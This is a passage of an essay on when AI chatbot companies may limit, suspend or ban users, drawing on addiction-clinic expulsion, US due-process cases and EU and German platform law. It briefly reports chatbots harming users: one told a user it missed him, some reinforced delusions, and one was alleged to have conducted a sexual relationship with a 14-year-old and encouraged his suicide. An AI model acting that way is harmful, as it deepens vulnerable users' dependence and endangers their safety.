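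Clinics expelled people to protect other patients, save places for those who would benefit and keep a good reputation. Some staff thought that continuing to treat a patient who was still drinking would shield him from the consequences, and that expulsion would make him see how serious his problem was. White and colleagues found no research testing these beliefs. They thought expulsion more often led to despair and further drug use, especially if the patient then lost a job or custody of a child. Expulsion also put the blame on the patient, so the clinic never had to ask whether its treatment was any good.

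The American Society of Addiction Medicine (ASAM) has since come to much the same view. Its *Engagement and Retention of Nonabstinent Patients in Substance Use Treatment* (2024) tells programmes not to require abstinence and to expel patients only as a last resort. ASAM points out that doctors don't drop a diabetic who struggles with his diet. It accepts that a clinic may have to discharge someone who endangers others, for example by selling drugs to other patients. Even then, the clinic should try to hand the patient over to another provider in person, make sure they can still get their medication, and tell them what would allow them to return. By 2021 programmes reported expelling nearly 5% of patients, although ASAM suspects the true rate is much higher.

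One objection to applying this to AI is that a clinic supplies the treatment, while a chatbot may be supplying the drug. An alcoholic loses help when a clinic expels him, but not when a pub refuses to serve him, and few people would say the pub must keep serving him because drinking is a symptom of his condition. For the man with the licence plates, ChatGPT is more like the pub, at least while it agrees with him. So the argument about symptoms doesn't show that a provider must continue a conversation that is making someone worse. White and colleagues would probably accept this, since they recognise a duty to protect patients from treatment that harms them.

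Some of their other points apply better. If someone has partly lost the ability to stop, punishing them for not stopping makes little sense, so a company shouldn't treat unsafe reliance as a violation or record it as one. There is also no good reason to assume suddenly losing access will help a lonely person think more clearly. And a company that bans a user for getting too attached may never investigate why its chatbot told him it missed him.

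White and colleagues also suspected that clinics used expulsion to get rid of their most troublesome patients. AI companies could be tempted to do the same, because a distressed user brings a risk of lawsuits and bad publicity that may far outweigh the revenue from a monthly subscription. Closing the account would remove much of that risk whether or not it helped the user.

### When a limit is justified

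A provider has a good case for limiting an adult for their own good if it can meet four conditions:

- It has evidence of harm beyond the number of hours the person spends.
- It has good reason to doubt that the person can currently make this choice for themselves.
- It has tried milder measures, or they would clearly be too slow.
- The person has somewhere else to turn for the help the chatbot was giving.

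A novelist who spends ten hours a day with Claude and writes about murder doesn't meet even the first condition. A company that limited her would be punishing her for working hard.

A widow who talks to an AI companion every evening and has stopped going to choir is a harder case. Research on companions gives some reason to think she would be happier at choir. But if she can explain why she prefers to stay at home, she is entitled to stay there. The company could ask how she feels about the time she spends with the companion, and should leave the decision to her.

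The manic user meets the first two conditions. The messages show that this person has hardly slept, and someone in that state may be unable to weigh the risks. The chatbot can suggest sleep and stop encouraging grand plans. If the user keeps sending messages, a pause until morning is reasonable, provided the user can still reach emergency help. A permanent ban would be unreasonable because manic episodes end.

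Nobody can properly assess a stranger's mental capacity from chats. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Judging the user's capacity is surely harder. So a company should keep these limits short and easy to undo, because wrongly limiting someone for eight hours usually does little damage.

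A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about confiding in an AI because there seemed to be no one else. The condition about having somewhere else to turn protects such a person from losing their only confidant, but it also seems to require a company to keep providing companionship that may be isolating them further.

The company can let this person keep talking to the chatbot while stopping it from discouraging other friendships. ASAM finds that a list of services is often not enough, so the company can also do more than display a phone number. The chatbot could help the person draft a message to an old friend. But if the conversation is reinforcing a delusion, the company shouldn't let that continue just because the person has no one else to talk to.

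### Reminders, changed replies, time limits and suspension

The mildest measure is a break reminder, which OpenAI shows during long sessions. It leaves the choice with the user, so Mill would have little reason to object, and someone who gets one unnecessarily is only briefly annoyed. It probably does little for someone who is manic. OpenAI's announcement gives figures for its improved model but none for the reminders. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) suggests showing reminders more often as use escalates and occasionally asking how the companion fits into the person's social life. The answers could at least give the company information that it can't get from hours of use.

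Changing the model's behaviour does more, and should usually come before any limit on the user. OpenAI estimates that a 2025 update led to about 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards on emotional reliance, though this measures ChatGPT's replies, not whether users got better. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user prefers talking to AI over real people, and the model replies that it wants to add to what people give the user, not replace them. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives firmer support, because it suggests that making a model less like a friend can reduce attachment without making the model less helpful.

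This measure has drawbacks too. The user whose companion turned cold after an update felt rejected, so a company should make such changes gradually and explain them. The measure can also make the service worse for other users. HODL FM's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT’s mental health safeguards* quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company's restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". OpenAI has tried to limit this effect by sending sensitive conversations to particular models, a plan it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025).

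A time limit is less precise, because hours of use are a poor guide to harm. If it applies to everyone, the company doesn't have to diagnose anybody, but it will interrupt the novelist as often as the man with the licence plates. If it applies only to people the company is worried about, the company again faces all the problems of detecting who they are.

Time limits work better when users set them, and every provider could offer that option now. Someone with bipolar disorder could ask, while well, for their account to lock from midnight until morning, even if they change their mind at 1 a.m. The company would then be enforcing the person's own decision, which answers most of the objection that such limits are paternalistic.

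Suspension is seldom worth it, because the user loses help with recipes and work along with the delusional conversations. It also may not stop those conversations. Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 services at once, but OpenAI can block only its own. The man with the licence plates could start again that evening with another company's chatbot, and nobody there would know what had happened before. A company might still suspend someone who is in serious danger and keeps getting round every narrower measure, but it should set an end date and let the person keep a copy of their chats.

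### Children and teenagers

Mill exempted children from his argument, and a company can reasonably limit a 13-year-old without showing that this particular child can't judge the risks. It can also act on weaker evidence of harm, because a child who loses an evening with a chatbot usually loses less than an adult who loses a tool for work, and a mistake about a child's safety may be much worse.

KQED reports that Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14. His mother's lawsuit claims that he had spent months in an emotional and sexual relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, and that it encouraged him to take his own life. A company doesn't need evidence from a randomised trial to stop a chatbot from conducting a sexual relationship with a child. There is less evidence about ordinary heavy use by children, because the large trials mostly studied adults.

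The other two conditions still matter. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, describes a user who had a panic attack on waking to find the site unavailable. A teenager like that needs warning before a limit starts and someone to talk to when it does. The study defines dependence by what a teenager neglects for the chatbot as well as how often they use it, and a parent is far more likely than OpenAI to notice that their daughter has stopped seeing her friends.

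Parents are usually the right people to set time limits for a child, and OpenAI announced parental controls in September 2025. But some children confide in a chatbot because of what happens at home, so a company shouldn't automatically send parents whatever a child has written. It also needs some limits that work without a parent, because many children's parents will never open the settings.

Limits that apply to all minors, such as Character.AI's, avoid singling out a child as disturbed, but they require the company to know who is a minor. If the company mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult should be able to prove their age quickly, without having to show that they are mentally well.

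## How courts decide how much process is due

The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law", but doesn't say what that process is. Since 1970 the Supreme Court has developed a method for deciding what sort of hearing a person should get, and whether it must come before the loss or can follow it. Whether or not this method binds private companies, it is useful to an AI company that wants to treat its users fairly, because the company also has to choose whether to check before it acts or afterwards.

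### Welfare recipients who could not wait

In the late 1960s New York City stopped Juan DeJesus's welfare payments because he had refused counselling for drug addiction, though he said he didn't use drugs. He was one of 20 named plaintiffs in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), and the city restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint.

After people sued, the city adopted a procedure that gave recipients more protection than many banned chatbot users get. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility first had to discuss those doubts with the recipient. If the caseworker still wanted to stop the payments and a supervisor agreed, the city sent a letter explaining why. The recipient then had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file, and could submit a written statement. If that official upheld the decision, the payments stopped at once,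 and the recipient could have a full hearing later.

The Court held that this wasn't enough, because people on welfare had nothing else to live on. Someone who wrongly lost the payments would be desperate immediately, and trying to find food and rent money would leave little energy for fighting the welfare office. The Court also thought that most recipients couldn't argue their case well on paper. The city therefore had to let them appear in person and question any witnesses against them before it stopped the money. They could bring a lawyer, though the city didn't have to provide one. The official in charge had to be impartial and uninvolved in the original decision, and had to give reasons based only on the evidence at the hearing.

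Justice Hugo Black objected that the city would have to keep paying people it believed were cheating, and would rarely get the money back. The majority accepted that cost, and thought the city could reduce it by holding hearings quickly.

The Court's point that losing a benefit can make it harder to contest the loss also applies to some AI users, although hardly anyone would go hungry without Claude. For example, someone who can't write a letter without ChatGPT may need it to appeal against losing access.

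### Disability payments that could stop first

The Court soon extended similar protection beyond welfare. Resnik's *Constituting Security and Fairness* describes how Nebraska prisoners won the right in 1974 to be heard before a prison took away time they had earned off their sentences. Two years later the Court began to narrow these protections.

The case concerned a man named Eldridge, who had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, got reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and concluded that he was no longer disabled. It sent him its reasons and invited him to submit more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not back strain, and that the agency already had enough evidence to show he was disabled. His payments stopped. He could have asked for reconsideration and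 then a hearing, but that would have taken more than a year, so he went to court and relied on *Goldberg*.

He lost. Justice Lewis Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote that courts should weigh three factors:

- the person's interest, meaning what they stand to lose;
- the risk that the present procedure will take it from them by mistake, and how much another safeguard would probably reduce that risk;
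- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would cost.

On the first, Powell thought a disabled worker usually needed the payments less than a welfare recipient did, because disability benefits didn't depend on being poor and a worker who won would get back pay. On the second, the decision rested mostly on medical findings, which doctors can report well in writing, whereas welfare cases often depended on whether somebody was telling the truth. As for cost, Powell expected most people to demand a hearing if their payments continued until it was over. The money spent on people who didn't qualify might then leave less for those who did.

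Justice William Brennan noted in dissent that while Eldridge waited, his family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. Back pay wouldn't undo that, just as a refund wouldn't help a freelancer who missed a deadline because her account was closed for two weeks.

The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Eldridge's supporters cited a reversal rate of 58.6%, which counted only people who had lost at the second look and then appealed again. Among everyone who had lost benefits, the rate was 12.2%, or 3.3% without the mistakes that the agency fixed at the second look, which typically took two months. Powell thought these figures were relevant but not decisive, partly because people could submit new evidence on appeal. An AI company that reverses 60% of appealed bans may likewise be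 wrong about most of its bans or very few, because the users who appeal may not be representative of everyone it bans.

### The Crafts and their two electricity bills

The closest precedent to an account ban is a dispute over a gas and electricity bill. In October 1972 Willie and Mary Craft moved into a house in Memphis that had once been a duplex and still had two sets of meters. Based on what the seller told them, they assumed the second set was inactive. In 1973 they began to get two bills, one for Willie S. Craft and one for a "Willie C. Craft". They hired a contractor to combine the meters, but he did it wrong, and the second bill kept coming.

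The city's utility cut off Mary Craft's household five times for not paying. She missed work several times to go to its offices, but never got a satisfactory explanation or learned where to go next.

Before each cut-off, the utility sent the Crafts a "final notice" telling them to pay by a certain date or lose their service. It enclosed a flyer with these notices. In some districts the flyer invited people who had trouble paying to see a credit counsellor, and didn't mention disputes. The flyer for other districts did, but nobody could show that the Crafts had received it. The utility handled 33,000 complaints about high bills in 1973, but one of its senior officers admitted that it had never sent customers a description of how to dispute a bill, so they had to find out by word of mouth.

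In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the Crafts, who were customers of the utility. Tennessee law let a utility disconnect people only for good cause, so customers had a right to service that the Constitution protected. Before cutting customers off, the utility had to tell them where, when and with whom they could dispute the bill. It also had to let them make their case to an employee who could correct a mistake. The meeting could be informal. The Court left open whether customers should ever get more, such as a written decision.

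The justices reached this result by applying the *Mathews* factors. Losing heat or water even briefly can endanger someone's health. The risk of error was real because the utility relied on computers, and the Court cited a New York case in which 16% of the complaints that a regulator investigated had ended in the customer's favour. A meeting would burden the utility little, since at least 30 days already passed between the bill and the cut-off. The utility argued that customers could sue, but the sums were usually too small to be worth hiring a lawyer.

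Justice John Paul Stevens thought all this trivialized the Constitution. The notice prominently displayed a telephone number, and the 30 or 40 employees who answered could delay a cut-off for three days. In his view, any customer could work out how to query a wrong bill without instructions. He also thought fear of paying damages would make a utility more careful than a vague duty to hold "some kind of hearing" would.

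Stevens has a point about the telephone number, but his argument about damages doesn't apply to AI companies, whose contracts cap damages at a few months' payments or a couple of hundred dollars. Most users also have no number to call. The 70 people Anthropic suspended at the agricultural company were in much the same position as Mary Craft. They knew they had lost service and could appeal, but a day and a half later they still hadn't reached anyone who could explain or end the suspension.

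Unlike the Memphis utility, Anthropic and OpenAI tell banned users how to appeal. But the appeal usually comes after the cut-off, and the U.S. Supreme Court wanted the Crafts to have their meeting before it. Hearing the customer first makes sense for an unpaid bill, because another month of electricity costs the utility a modest and predictable amount. It makes equal sense for a subscriber who has connected the wrong outside tool to Google's coding app, but it would be reckless for someone who is using an AI model to rob pensioners.

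### What a safeguard is worth

The *Mathews* factors can be read as a calculation, though Powell didn't write one down. Let *L* be what an innocent user loses in a wrongful ban, *d* the amount by which a safeguard lowers the chance of one, and *C* the cost of the safeguard. The company should add it when

*d* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a company is about to ban a user, and a $10 review would cut the chance that the ban is wrong by 3 percentage points. If a wrongful ban would cost the user $500, the review is worth 0.03 × $500, or $15, and the company should do it. At a loss of $50, the review is worth only $1.50, and the company should skip it. The break-even point is a loss of about $333.

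The company often can't tell these two users apart, but it can offer a review to anyone who asks, since someone who stands to lose $500 is much more likely to ask than someone who stands to lose $50. The Memphis utility similarly had to give every customer the notice, but only those who objected would take up an employee's time.

Notice easily passes the test. If adding a line to an email saying how to appeal costs a cent, it is worth doing for the $500 user even if it prevents only one wrongful ban in 40,000.

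Three points is also a small improvement. In the earlier invented example, a detector flagged 598,500 people and only 17% of the flags were right. Human review saved 474,525 innocent people from a ban, which lowered the chance that a flag would lead to a wrongful ban by about 79 percentage points. The review would therefore be worth nearly $40 even to someone who would lose only $50 from a wrongful ban. The reviewers also let 4,950 violators go, and any harm those people do next counts against the review. A company with a less accurate detector should spend more on checking its flags.

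The company pays for the review, but the user bears most of the loss from a wrongful ban. Suppose the company would have made another $60 from the $500 user. The review is then worth only 0.03 × $60, or $1.80, to the company, so it will ban the user without one. A company that considers only its own gains and losses will therefore review too few bans, even if it calculates those amounts correctly.

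### When a guilty user can do harm in the meantime

So far the calculation has ignored what happens during the review. Let *g* be the chance that the user is guilty, and *H* the harm that a guilty user would do to other people before the review is finished. If the account stays open until then, the review is worth doing when

*d* × *L* > *C* + *g* × *H*

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the user with $500 at stake is guilty. If a guilty user would do $2 of harm during a two-day review, the full cost is $10 plus $1.80. That is less than $15, so the company should review first. If a guilty user would do $20 of harm, the cost rises to $28, and the company should not leave the account open during the review. The answer changes when the harm, *H*, passes about $5.56. Someone who shares a password might do less harm than that in two days, but a romance scammer could take a victim's savings in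 an afternoon.

The company should still do the review, but it can suspend the account first. A guilty user then can't do harm through that account in the meantime. An innocent user loses two days' use, worth perhaps $20, but avoids the other $480 of the loss. The review is now worth 0.03 × $480, or $14.40, which is still more than it costs.

Judges reached much the same conclusion without doing a calculation. In *Goldberg* the Court noted that officials may act first and hold a hearing later when the public is in danger and the private interest matters less, such as when they seize food unfit to eat. In *Memphis Light* it described another exception, for decisions that are already reliable. A state could revoke a driver's licence before any new hearing if the driver had a string of traffic convictions, because the driver could have contested each one in court. An AI company could treat repeated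 warnings the same way, but only if users had a real chance to contest each warning when they got it.

### The parts of a fair hearing

A company that decides to give users a hearing still has to decide what goes into it. The federal judge Henry Friendly (1975), in *Some Kind of Hearing*, drew up a list of possible elements. According to Ballotpedia, they include:

- an unbiased tribunal;
- notice of the proposed action and the grounds for it;
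- a chance to argue against it;
- the right to present evidence and call witnesses;
- the right to know the opposing evidence;
- the right to cross-examine the other side's witnesses;
- a decision based only on the evidence presented;
- the chance to have a lawyer;
- a record of the proceedings.

If these are treated as separate items, a company can adopt some without the others. Telling a user which rule they broke and reading their answer costs very little. Lawyers and witnesses would be excessive for most disputes over a $20 subscription, but might not be for a firm like Belo that had lost 60 accounts.

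An unbiased tribunal need not be expensive. Under *Goldberg*, the welfare department's own officials could decide, as long as they hadn't taken part in the decision under review. An AI company could follow that rule by giving each appeal to a reviewer who had no part in the original decision. Rerunning the same classifier on the same messages would not satisfy the rule, because it would probably repeat any mistake.

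The hardest item is the right to know the opposing evidence. Tanwe, the ChatGPT user who believes that recruiters' résumés set off a cyber-abuse ban, could have explained the phrase "exploit development" in one sentence if OpenAI had pointed to it. But the same information would show a scammer which phrase to avoid. The company can usually avoid this problem by naming the rule and the conversation but not the words or the score that triggered the flag. That lets an innocent user explain the conversation without revealing much about the detector to a guilty one.

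Cross-examination is of little use when the only evidence comes from a program. It is more useful when a ban began with another person's complaint, because that person may be mistaken or have a grudge.

### Whether a hearing matters if it changes nothing

By the calculation above, a hearing that never changes the result is worthless, because *d* is zero. The law professor Jerry Mashaw objected in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* that the Court had concentrated on technique and neglected the values that due process is meant to serve. Dignity is one of them. Most people accused of something want to hear the accusation and give their side, and being refused is humiliating, even for someone who is guilty and will lose anyway.

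Including humiliation in the user's loss, *L*, would miss some cases, because *L* counts only when the ban is a mistake, and a company can also humiliate people it was right to ban. Dignity would need its own term, *D*, for the value of being heard at all. The company would then add a hearing when *d* × *L* + *D* > *C*. For the user with $50 at stake, the $10 review would be worth doing if *D* were more than $8.50. But nobody knows what *D* is, so a company that dislikes hearings can always decide that it is small.

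Dignity works better as the basis for a minimum amount of process. A company could give every banned person a reason and a chance to reply, then use the calculation to decide who gets more. This would cost little and would also protect people whose losses are hard to value, such as a widow whose chats are mostly about her husband.

It is less clear how far giving users a reason respects their dignity. A user can understand an email that says a program scored their messages at 0.93 and still feel that nobody has listened.

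*Fair Hearing in Historical Perspective* (1979) ranks the final triumph of the computer above nuclear war among its fears for the next century, and describes the struggle to get "a sensible human response" out of the system. It suggests that Friendly may have had something similar in mind. If a model judged appeals more accurately and cheaply than staff do, the calculation would favour the model, but someone who cares about dignity might still want a person to read the appeal. A company could reasonably have the model review appeals first and provide a human reviewer on request, at least when the user has a lot to lose.

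### Written rules for platforms

Companies now make most of these choices themselves. Van Loo (2020), in *Federal Rules of Platform Procedure*, argues that the law should require large online platforms to follow minimum procedures. The article is about Amazon, Facebook, Airbnb and Google rather than chatbots, but many of the disputes are similar. In 2017 Facebook indefinitely suspended hundreds of women for posting "men are scum". Amazon has removed sellers, ending their livelihoods, because of accusations that competitors had sometimes made up.

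Van Loo uses credit card companies and credit bureaus, which are also private businesses, as models for platforms. Federal law already makes them give timely notice and investigate disputes reasonably, because a wrong entry in a credit report can make someone lose out on a flat or a job. Van Loo would consider similar duties for platforms, along with limits on closing accounts, an independent appeals board, and class actions, in which many users sue together. Part of the aim is to stop one company from making the rules, enforcing them and judging every dispute about them.

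Class actions would help with the problem the U.S. Supreme Court saw in *Memphis*, where each customer had lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. An independent board may be even more useful for AI bans than for credit card disputes, because an AI company that hears an appeal is judging its own decision, while a card company is deciding between a shop and a customer.

Van Loo admits that there is no rigorous equation for deciding whether the benefits of another layer of procedure outweigh its burdens, and that competition sometimes pushes companies to treat people fairly without a law. Both are good reasons to start with the least burdensome duties. A rule that every banned user must get a reason and an answer from someone who can reverse the ban would be easy to justify. It would be harder to justify also keeping every account open until that answer arrives, because scammers could keep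 using their accounts for as long as they could prolong their appeals.

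## Which laws bind a private AI company

The Crafts could rely on the Constitution because the city of Memphis owned the utility that kept cutting them off. Catherine Jackson's electricity company in Pennsylvania was private. When it cut her off over unpaid bills, she argued it owed her notice and a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974). The state regulated the company closely and she could hardly buy electricity from anyone else, but the Court didn't treat the cut-off as an act of the state. OpenAI and Anthropic have more competitors than that company did, so a banned user who sued them under the due process clause would almost certainly lose.

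### Why American users usually lose

The Court reasoned the same way in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had chosen a private non-profit to run public-access television channels in Manhattan. The non-profit suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it, and they sued, claiming it had violated their freedom of speech. By five votes to four, the Court held that the Constitution didn't bind the non-profit, because private parties as well as governments have traditionally hosted other people's speech. Like the producers' free speech claim, a due process claim requires an act of the state.

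A private company's decision can count as the government's if the government forced the company to make it or made it jointly with the company. If a federal agency ordered OpenAI to ban a journalist, the journalist might have a constitutional claim, but a user whom OpenAI bans under its own rules does not.

Banned users have also sued for discrimination and breach of contract. Goldman and Miers (2021), in *Online Account Terminations/Content Removals and the Benefits of Internet Services*, collected 62 American cases about closed accounts or removed content. The companies won every case that reached a final outcome, about 90% of them at an early stage. More than half of the plaintiffs had no lawyer, but those with lawyers did no better. Goldman and Miers warn that the collection is incomplete and doesn't support reliable statistics, though a few missing cases would hardly change the overall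 pattern.

Terms of service protect AI companies, and the First Amendment protects their editorial choices. The companies also rely on Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from many lawsuits over material other people supply, but it may protect them less than it protects social media companies. Facebook is deciding what to publish when it removes a post, but OpenAI publishes nothing when someone asks ChatGPT about a rash, so closing that person's account doesn't look much like an editorial decision. That person would still have to overcome the contract's terms, which let OpenAI end access if it "determines" that the user broke its rules.

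A company takes a greater legal risk by promising notice than by banning someone. *Another Example of How "Notice and Explanations" Requirements are a Liability Trap*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes one case. A content producer called Shared complained that Facebook had removed it from a publishing programme three times without warning, although Facebook's terms promised "good faith efforts" to give notice. Facebook later closed Shared's account. In 2022 a federal judge ruled that Section 230 barred Shared's claims about the closure, even when Shared reframed them as claims about lost data. The judge let the claims about notice and explanations continue, but they failed in 2025, mainly because Shared had sued too late.

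Goldman advises companies not to make such promises, or to word them so loosely that nobody can sue over them. This is probably good advice for a company, but it means the companies that promise least have an advantage under American law. Google takes a small risk by promising notice "when reasonably possible", which Anthropic avoids by not promising notice at all.

### The doctor MetLife dropped

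California has an exception that might help a few AI users. Its courts have long required some private organisations to act fairly before they expel someone. In 1896 the Supreme Court of California ruled that a mutual aid society of Swiss immigrants had to give a member notice and a chance to defend himself. The court later applied similar principles to a trade union, associations of orthodontists and a hospital. Its most useful decision for an AI user is *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Ins. Co* (2000).

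Louis Potvin was an obstetrician with more than 35 years' experience and a former president of his county's medical association. In 1990 he joined MetLife's lists of preferred doctors, which steered the insurer's customers to him. His contract let either side leave with or without cause on 30 days' notice. Two years later MetLife dropped him. When he pressed for a reason, MetLife said his malpractice history didn't meet its standard, which excluded anyone with more than two lawsuits or more than $50,000 in payouts. Patients had sued Potvin four times, all before he joined. Three had abandoned their claims and the fourth had settled for $713,000. He asked for a hearing, but MetLife didn't respond.

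Potvin said he lost most of his patients. He had to tell other insurers that MetLife had removed him, and they removed him too.

The court held, by four votes to three, that an insurer may owe a doctor fair procedure before removing him, but only if it is so powerful that the removal would significantly impair an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practise in a particular area, and so affect an important economic interest. An insurer with that much power needs a rational reason and a fair process, even if the contract has a "without cause" clause. The court didn't decide whether MetLife had that much power, and sent the case back so that Potvin could try to prove it.

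If Anthropic banned a freelance programmer in Oakland and she sued under *Potvin*, she would first have to persuade a court to extend the case from insurers and professional bodies to AI companies. She would then have to show that losing Claude seriously limits what an ordinary, competent programmer in her area can do for a living. Because the test is objective, her own lost income would be relevant but not enough. At present she would probably fail, because a programmer who loses Claude can open a ChatGPT account or rent an open-weight model.

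She would have a much better case if AI companies shared a list of banned users and the others refused her too, much like what happened to Potvin when the other insurers dropped him. A developer might also have a case if one company came to control a tool that everyone in the trade needed.

*Potvin* protects an economic interest, so it offers very little to most dependent users. A widower who loses the AI companion he talks to every evening has no claim under it, however distressing the loss. A blind man who uses a chatbot to read his post has no claim either, unless perhaps he also needs it for work.

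Justice Janice Rogers Brown, who dissented, thought the majority had made doctors a protected class. Textile workers and bank employees lose their jobs without a hearing, and some lose their homes as well. She also thought insurers couldn't predict when they had enough power to owe anyone a hearing. An AI company would face the same uncertainty unless it gave every banned user a hearing.

Brown wanted the legislature to decide such questions, and noted that two bills to give doctors similar rights had failed. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, has proposed legislation that would require dominant online platforms to explain a proposed action, let the user present evidence, and have an independent person decide. The proposal requires more procedure than *Potvin*, but it too applies only to powerful companies, and a court or regulator might not consider any one AI company dominant.

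### Facebook's terms in a German court

German courts have done more for banned users. In July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, decided the cases of two Facebook users. Facebook had removed their posts about migrants as hate speech and temporarily blocked them from posting. The court accepted that Facebook could forbid speech that criminal law allows, but found its standard terms unfair to users because they didn't commit the company to a proper procedure.

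Facebook's terms had to require it to tell the user promptly after removing a post, if not before. Before blocking an account, Facebook had to tell the user what it planned and why, let them reply, and then decide again. It could block an account without first hearing the user only under narrow exceptions set out in the terms.

The clauses Facebook had relied on were invalid because they did not provide for a fair procedure, so it had no right under them to remove the posts or block the accounts. A *Potvin* claim would make a company follow a fair procedure, but under the German ruling, a company without one in its contract could lose the power to remove posts or block accounts at all.

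German law has protected people from exclusion in cases that have nothing to do with speech. In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court considered a football fan whom clubs had barred from stadiums across the country. It held that someone who opens a large event to the general public can't exclude people without a factual reason, and must normally hear them first. The fan lost because the clubs' suspicion of him was based on facts. The decision helps answer an AI company that argues the Facebook ruling was about public debate, and that ending a private chat silences nobody. That argument has some force, because the court in the Facebook case weighed users' freedom of expression against the company's freedom to run its business.

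If a German court took the same view of chatbots, it would likely strike down a clause that let a company cut off anyone at any time without notice. It would probably allow an exception for active scams if the company spelled it out. The result is less certain than it was for Facebook because a banned chatbot user, unlike a fan barred from every stadium, can usually go elsewhere.

### The Digital Services Act

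The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022. It regulates *intermediary services*, which carry or store information that users provide, and gives them more duties the more they do with it. A *hosting service* stores information at a user's request. An *online platform* is a hosting service that also spreads the information to the public, as a social network does. Five of the Act's articles matter most to someone who loses an account:

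| Article | What the company must do | Which services |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Enforce its rules diligently, objectively and proportionately | All intermediary services |
| 17 | Give reasons for a restriction, suspension or ban | Hosting services, including online platforms |
| 20 | Offer a free internal complaint for at least six months | Online platforms, except small ones |
| 21 | Take part in outside dispute settlement | Online platforms, except small ones |
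| 23 | Warn and then suspend people who often post clearly illegal content | Online platforms, except small ones |

Article 14 requires a company to enforce its rules proportionately and to consider users' fundamental rights when it does so. Banning someone for a minor first offence would therefore be hard to defend.

Article 17 requires a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. The company must give the facts it relied on, the rule or law it applied and why, how long the restriction lasts, whether it used automated tools, and how to contest the decision. The statement isn't due until the restriction begins, so the user may learn of a ban and the reason for it in the same email. The German court, by contrast, wanted Facebook to hear the user before a block. The company owes no statement if it doesn't have the user's contact details or if the content is deceptive commercial material sent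 in bulk.

A company can also formally comply without explaining much. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined 25 statements from 25 platforms in the EU's public database of such decisions, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is tiny, a language model did the first round of coding, and the email a user receives may contain more than the database entry. Still, a statement that names a rule without connecting it to what the person did would leave tanwe, who lost a ChatGPT account apparently over recruiters' résumés, almost as puzzled as no statement at all.

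Under Article 20, qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, so the platform can't fully automate them. If the user is still unhappy, Article 21 lets them choose an independent body, certified by a national regulator, to review the dispute. Users pay little or nothing, and if they win, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a very complex case. Its decision isn't binding.

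That is slow for someone who needs an account for work, but it answers part of an objection Eric Goldman makes to notice requirements. He worries on his blog about endless lawsuits over whether each explanation was detailed enough. A cheap outside body can settle many such disputes without a court, though users keep the right to sue.

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend people who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable period. Platforms must consider the amount of illegal content, its share of the person's material, its seriousness and, if they can tell, the person's intent. They must also suspend the handling of complaints from people who keep making clearly unfounded ones. This would stop a scammer from tying up reviewers with endless appeals.

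### Whether an ordinary chat account is covered

Most people use ChatGPT for private conversations, and Articles 20, 21 and 23 don't cover those. Under the Act, information reaches the public only when the user asks the service to make it available to a potentially unlimited number of people. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash hasn't asked OpenAI to show the question to anyone. The articles might cover a user who publishes a custom chatbot for anyone to try, unless publishing is only a minor feature that can't work without the rest of the service.

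Article 17 is harder because it covers any hosting service. ChatGPT stores users' messages and files, often for years, and users expect to find them when they log in. That fits the definition of hosting fairly well. The recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the articles, give file storage and cloud computing as examples. They also make the classification depend on what a service technically does. OpenAI could reply that people use ChatGPT to generate new text and that storage is incidental.

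Article 17 probably covers an account with saved chats. When a company combines several services, the Act applies to those that fall within its scope, so it can cover the storage even if it doesn't cover the model's answers. OpenAI also ends that storage when it closes the account. But a court could reject this interpretation.

Even on that reading, Article 17 applies only when the company objects to information the user provided. It would cover someone OpenAI bans for requesting a program that steals passwords, but not someone who loses access for using a VPN or for paying with a card that too many accounts share. It also wouldn't cover someone the company suspends only for chatting all night, unless the company treats what they typed as a breach of its rules. Article 14 has much the same limit.

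If OpenAI bans a user in the EU over a prompt, the Digital Services Act probably entitles the user to reasons, but not to an internal appeal or out-of-court dispute settlement. Article 12 gives users of every intermediary service the right to contact the company by means that don't rely solely on automated tools, but it doesn't require the company to reconsider the ban.

### What ChatGPT's designation changes

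The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). A service qualifies when it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million users there. They point out that many more people use the chat, which doesn't always search the web, and that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service".

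The designation mostly adds duties about risks to society. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, children and mental well-being, pay for independent audits, and give researchers access to data. The designation doesn't give banned users a right to complain under Article 20, because a search engine, even a very large one, isn't automatically an online platform. It also doesn't add a right to reasons under Article 17, which applies only to hosting services.

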